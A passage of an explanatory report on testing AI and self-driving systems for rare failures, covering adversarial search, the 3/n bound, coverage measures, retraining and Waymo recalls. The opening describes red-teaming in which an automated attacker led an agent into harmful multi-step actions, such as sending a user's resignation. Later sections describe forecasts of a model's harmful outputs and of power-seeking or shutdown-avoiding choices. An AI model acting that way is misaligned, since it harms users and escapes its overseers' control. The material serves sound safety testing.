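OpenAI reports that its adversary got the agent to carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks. It published no success rates and no comparison with a simpler search, so the benefit of the reinforcement learning and the rehearsals is unknown.

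### The importance of a fair baseline

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a system meant to add a sentence to a story without injuring anyone in it. One model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. About 0.003% of the sentences that passed still described one, but this estimate rests on only two failures.

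To find one failure at that rate, people would have to label about 30,000 random examples, which would cost about $10,000. Redwood instead paid contractors to rewrite sentences until the classifier missed an injury, using a tool that suggested which words to replace. The contractors found a failure every 13 minutes, at about $8 per failure, which the researchers described as about 1,000 times cheaper.

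That figure combines the benefit of the tool with the benefit of having a person look for failures on purpose. In a direct comparison, contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes per failure, so the tool made them only about 1.5 times as fast. Against a classifier trained on earlier attacks, they needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it, a factor of 1.7. At the same hourly pay, finding a failure in the original classifier without the tool would cost about $12, roughly 1/800 of the cost of random sampling.

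Random sampling finds failures only among sentences that the story model produces, while the contractors could write sentences that it would almost never produce. Training on the contractors' examples doubled the time needed to find another failure but had no measurable effect on the failure rate for ordinary sentences.

A fair baseline for OpenAI's attacker would be skilled people, or the same language model without the extra training, given the same budget and simulator.

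### Forecasting failures from a small test

A model may pass 1,000 tests and still fail once in a million uses, which for a popular model can mean many times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures from queries on which the model has not yet failed. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the researchers can find the probability of one specific harmful response without waiting for the model to produce it.

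The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure p for a few hundred or a thousand queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n to predict the most dangerous query among n.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts this straight line for many distributions. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

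Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured average errors in powers of ten, which the table shows as factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| p of the most dangerous query | 50 times | 250 times |
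| Share of queries with p above a threshold* | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful response* | 20 times | 320 times |

*Forecast from 1,000 queries.

For the most dangerous query, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. The tail method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

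Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, across different system prompts (the model's standing instructions). Their predicted probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that it might behave differently on open-ended tasks.

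Forecasts can also help a tester divide a budget between attackers. Using forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing the queries led to the more effective use of the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. The figure rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption. The method would also take more computation for agents, because a harmful action may depend on what the tools return over many steps, so a tester usually can't read its probability from a single response. Running each of 1,000 situations 100 times to estimate that probability would take 100,000 runs, though the tester could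 stop early on situations that look safe, since the line uses only the ten highest scores.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem in which they could check the answers. They fed random text to small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They first found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random samples of each type of text. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

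Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find text that made the token more likely. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, can estimate the token's probability even if no run produces it. For each run, it records the model's activation, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its final scores, and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these samples that would produce the token.

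Wu and Hilton compared methods using the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low, which would be falsely reassuring, has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Importance sampling generally did best, and both approaches beat random testing.

The artificial samples are accurate only if the two parts are independent, not merely uncorrelated. If the parts tend to be extreme in the same runs, pairing them at random breaks up the combinations that produce the rare token, and the estimate is too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this source of bias. Wu and Hilton still see promise in such methods, because developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that no search has found. Their largest model had four layers and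 the failure was a single token, whereas an agent's failure may depend on thousands of tokens and on what its tools return.

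## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, either the system is reliable or the search was too weak to find its failures. A tester who used random testing can calculate how strongly this result supports reliability, but one who used a guided search first has to find out how good the search is at finding failures.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that each run fails with probability P. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. To find the largest P that is still plausible after a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

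(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

P ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(1 − P) ≈ −P, which holds when P is small. After n runs without a failure, the failure probability is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the commercial truck planner that had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

If a planner passes all 2,000 simulated runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.15%, or 3/n for n runs. This means that a system that fails in 0.15% of runs or more would pass all 2,000 at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular planner's failure rate is below 0.15% also depends on how reliable such planners usually are. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the tester sees one failure and 6.3/n if the tester sees two.

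The runs also have to be independent draws from the disturbance model. Suppose the 2,000 runs are 100 slight variations on each of 20 recorded scenes, and all variations of a scene give the same result. The tester has then learned only as much as from 20 independent runs, so the bound is about 14%.

A tester may check the results after every run and stop as soon as the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n after n runs without a failure, is low enough. If the true failure rate is P, this bound is wrong only if the system has already passed about 3/P runs in a row, and the chance of that is 5% no matter when the tester stops. But the tester can't dismiss a failure as a glitch and start counting again. A system that fails in 0.15% of runs passes a block of 2,000 about 5% of the time, so a tester who tries 14 blocks has an even chance of getting at least one with no failures.

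### Why a guided search gives no such bound

The 3/n rule works because random runs sample every situation in proportion to its probability in real use. A guided search deliberately departs from those proportions. If it finds no failures in 2,000 runs with pedestrians waiting at the curb, and such situations make up 2% of real use, those runs give no direct information about the other 98%.

Importance weights can correct for this if the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each run, but the bound Dietrich and colleagues proved is weaker than 3/n after a clean result.

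A tester can also bound the failure probability by showing that a whole region of scenarios is safe. The failure probability is then at most the probability that a scenario falls outside that region. To claim a failure probability below one in 1,000, the tester needs a region that contains more than 99.9% of real use and a reason to believe that the scenarios between the tested ones are safe too.

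The simplest solution is to run random tests alongside the search. If 1,000 of the 2,000 runs are random and none fails, the bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The other 1,000 runs, which the search guides, don't lower this bound, but they may find a failure that 1,000 random runs would almost certainly miss.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant possibilities that a search has examined. Testers measure it in several ways, depending on what they count as a possibility.

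To measure *parameter-space coverage*, testers divide the space of scenario parameters into cells and count how many the search has visited. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion cells, so testers often settle for covering every pair of values. That takes at least 100 runs, because any two parameters have 100 combinations. But 100 runs can cover at most a tenth of the 1,000 combinations of any three parameters, so they can easily miss a failure that requires darkness, rain and a turning car together.

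The *number of failure modes* is a count of the different problems engineers have to fix. It depends on how finely they group the failures, and they can't tell from it how many modes they haven't found.

*Recall* is the share of a known set of failures that the search finds. It is the most direct measure, but it requires the known set first. Delecki and colleagues needed 2 billion random runs to obtain one for their lunar lander. Pooling the failures from several searches, as in the SimFusion experiments, takes less computation, but a failure that every search missed then doesn't lower the recall of any of them.

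These measures can differ greatly for the same search. Suppose that the crosswalk car has the earlier blind spot between 22 and 23 m, and that a search over distances from 0 to 64 m settles on those below 16 m. It reports 900 failures in 1,000 runs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Failures found | 900 |
| Share of the range of distances visited | 25% |
| Share of real use visited | 0.13% |
| Failure modes found | 1 of 2 |
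| Share of the failure probability found | 20% |

The tester doesn't know the last two numbers, and the 900 failures make the search look thorough, so mode collapse can hide a serious problem.

Comparing two different searches can give a rough estimate of how many failure modes both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 modes, the second finds 15, and 12 are found by both. The second search found 60% of the first one's modes. If it also found 60% of all modes, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. Together the searches found 23, so about two are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same failures, as they would in a simulator without a detector.

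In random testing, the chance that the next run reveals a new failure mode is about the number of modes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 10,000 random runs revealed 12 modes, three of them only once, that chance is about 3 in 10,000. Testers can use this estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, to decide when to stop looking for new modes. It is misleading for a guided search that keeps returning the same failure, because no mode is then seen exactly once and the estimate is zero even if other modes remain.

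### From an empty search to a safe system

An empty search is evidence that a system will be safe in real use only if three premises hold:

1. The disturbance model includes the situations that occur in real use, in roughly the right proportions.
2. What fails on the road also fails in the simulator.
3. The search would have found the failures that the simulator can show.

One objection to the first premise is that no model of traffic is exactly right, but a tester can allow for moderate errors with a safety factor. If no scenario is more than three times as likely on the road as in the model, the real failure probability is at most three times the simulated one, so the upper bound from 2,000 random runs without a failure rises from 0.15% to 0.45%.

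Multiplying the bound by a factor cannot account for situations that the model never produces, but new recordings can limit how common those situations are. If 1,000 randomly chosen new recordings contain none, the 3/n rule puts their share below 0.3%. In the worst case, the system fails in every such situation, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the upper bound on the failure rate and brings it to 0.75%.

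The second premise fails if, for example, the simulator has no detector or its tires grip too well. Testers can check this by recreating known real failures in the simulator. If only half of them recur, the simulator may be missing half of the failure probability, so the 0.45% doubles to 0.9% and the total becomes 1.2%, eight times the original bound. This correction assumes that the known failures are typical, but the ones developers can stage on a test track are mostly simple and slow.

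Random testing needs no separate argument for the third premise, because the 3/n rule already allows for the failures it is likely to miss, but a guided search does, because it may have found nothing only because it tested the wrong scenarios. A tester can measure how often the search misses failures by planting some. An engineer puts a defect into a copy of the driving software, such as a detector that ignores the darkest 1% of clothing, and a colleague who doesn't know about the defect runs the search.

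If the search finds all 20 planted failures, its recall for failures of this kind is at least 86% with 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Suppose the engineers initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system had a real failure mode of this kind. If a search with 86% recall finds nothing, that chance falls to about 12%. If the search finds only four of the 20 planted failures, finding no real ones lowers the chance only to about 44%.

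Engineers can plant only failures they have thought of. One remedy is to restore old defects that road tests or customers revealed and developers have since fixed, since nobody anticipated these failures at the time. But somebody did eventually notice them, so recall may still be lower for the failures that remain undiscovered than for the restored ones.

### Retraining on the failures found

When a search finds failures, developers often add them to the system's training data. The retrained system needs its own tests, so the n in the 3/n bound starts again from zero. Search tools built for the old version also become less useful. For example, a predictor trained before the developers fixed the detector may still rank dark clothing as the greatest danger, so the search wastes runs on it.

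A repair can look much better on the failures used to make it than on others. Guo and colleagues retrained a simple driving policy on crashes caused by their traffic generator. In the scenes used for tuning, the failure rate fell by 100% under moderate attacks and by 43% under stronger ones. In other scenes, it fell by only 30% to 37.5%. A developer who reran only the tuning scenes under moderate attacks would conclude that the problem was gone, although more than 60% of the failures remained in the other scenes.

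Training can also make the system worse in situations it used to handle. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan call this the "seesaw effect", according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese-language column on self-driving cars and construction zones. Testers therefore need to rerun scenarios the old version passed as well as those it failed.

One way to keep an adversary up to date is to train it together with the driving policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes one such method, ADV-0. For each traffic scene, a generator proposes several paths for another vehicle. ADV-0 estimates how badly the current policy would do against each proposed path by comparing that path with the policy's recent paths in the same scene, without running the simulator. It then trains the generator to produce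 more of the harmful paths, trains the policy against them, and repeats.

The researchers trained policies with six learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and in four kinds of adversarial traffic:

| Traffic used for training | Average crash rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 32.0% |
| Adversary with fixed rules | 28.7% |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed generator | 25.8% |
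| ADV-0 with an evolving generator | 24.0% |

Letting the generator evolve reduced the crash rate by 1.8 percentage points. The crash rate typically varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs of the same algorithm, so a developer who trains only once might see no benefit. The gain over recorded traffic was much larger.

An adversary rewarded for crashes also produces many that no driver could avoid. A driving policy trained on these crashes gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful or becomes too cautious. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a generator to prefer solvable scenarios. They called a scenario solvable if a rule-based driver, given every other vehicle's future path, could avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of the route. This training cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20. The average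 shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios were still dangerous.

Mei and colleagues also addressed outdated failure predictors. Their predictor receives a "fingerprint" of the current policy, a list of its actions in 149 standard situations. Of the 10% of cases the predictor rated most likely to fail, 88.5% were real failures. The method then trains the policy more often on scenarios where it is likely to fail.

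| Training method | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps to get below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
| Unrestricted adversary | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,000 |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 693,000 |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen by the predictor | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,000 |

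The full method reached the target in 40.6% fewer steps than the unrestricted adversary, not counting the simulations needed to prepare the generator and the predictor. In normal traffic, using the predictor to choose scenarios reduced crashes more than removing unsolvable scenarios did.

A scenario that the rule-based driver can't solve may still be solvable, since a better driver might have slowed down earlier. Testers should therefore keep such scenarios in a safety test, even if developers leave them out of training. These policies still crashed in more than one in ten normal scenes, so the results provide little evidence about how to repair a system that fails once in 100,000 runs.

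### What industry testers find usable

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked testers at a long-established car company which problems mattered most and which published methods could help. Four testers proposed 12 questions, six of them about how to tell when testing is complete. Five testers then rated the questions from 1 to 5. The top two, tied at an average of 4.4, were how end-to-end driving systems change testing and how to argue that testing of these systems is complete. In an end-to-end system, one neural network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. The next question, at 4.2, was how to validate a simulator's credibility.

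The researchers found 16 relevant papers on the first of these questions, all about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one on completeness. They presented all 17 to 21 of the company's testers, whose reactions included these:

| Method | Testers' reaction |
|---|---|
| Calculating the hardest situations that a car can still handle, from its braking and acceleration limits | Highly valuable |
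| A genetic search that temporarily freezes less important parameters | Highly useful |
| Subset simulation with Markov chains | Similar methods already in use, but limited by the number of parameters |
| Printed patterns on pedestrians' clothing that confuse the car | Highly relevant |
| MORLOT | Scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Changes to individual pixels | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record them |
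| Generating dangerous video in several stages | Promising, but hard to fit into existing tools |

The testers had seen cars fail to detect all or part of a pedestrian because of the color of the person's clothes, so the dark-clothing failure is a realistic example. They also said that many of the company's scenarios are recordings they can't freely change, so a search algorithm would have little to vary. Research papers rarely mention this obstacle. These opinions come from testers at one company who saw presentations of the methods but didn't try them.

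The one paper on completeness describes a method that collects real examples of driving tasks such as lane changes, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. The testers liked this approach, but Song and colleagues conclude that basic questions remain open, including what level of coverage to aim for and how coverage relates to safety.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

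Waymo tests its cars extensively in simulation but still had to recall its driving software several times in 2026. Its recall reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe what went wrong.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

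If a search counted only collisions as failures, this run would have passed, since the car hit nothing. How much an empty search shows therefore also depends on whether its definition of failure includes everything the developers want to prevent.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 vehicles over how they drive around construction zones. On April 11 and 19, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway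 driving on June 25.

In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the US and issued another recall, this time over closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

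An earlier repair is also in doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and covers software released from August 20, 2025 until an update on November 5. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

These reports don't describe Waymo's simulations, so they don't show whether the company had tested such situations or whether its simulator would have shown the failures. They do show that failures on the road are not independent. Seven cars failed on the same day because they ran the same software and met similar conditions. A per-run failure probability gives the average number of failures, but not the risk that many cars fail at once.

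### Simulation evidence in vehicle rules

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence. They must show that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. Showing this supports the premise that the simulator is accurate, but it does not guarantee that a search in the simulator was thorough.

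A manufacturer needs a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles before it can deploy autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads. Rules approved in 2026 require it to complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. It must also submit a "structured safety case", an organized argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

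By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that crashes happen less often than about once every 16,700 miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or 5,500 times as far, to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013. The required miles can reveal common problems, but evidence about rare ones has to come from the safety case.
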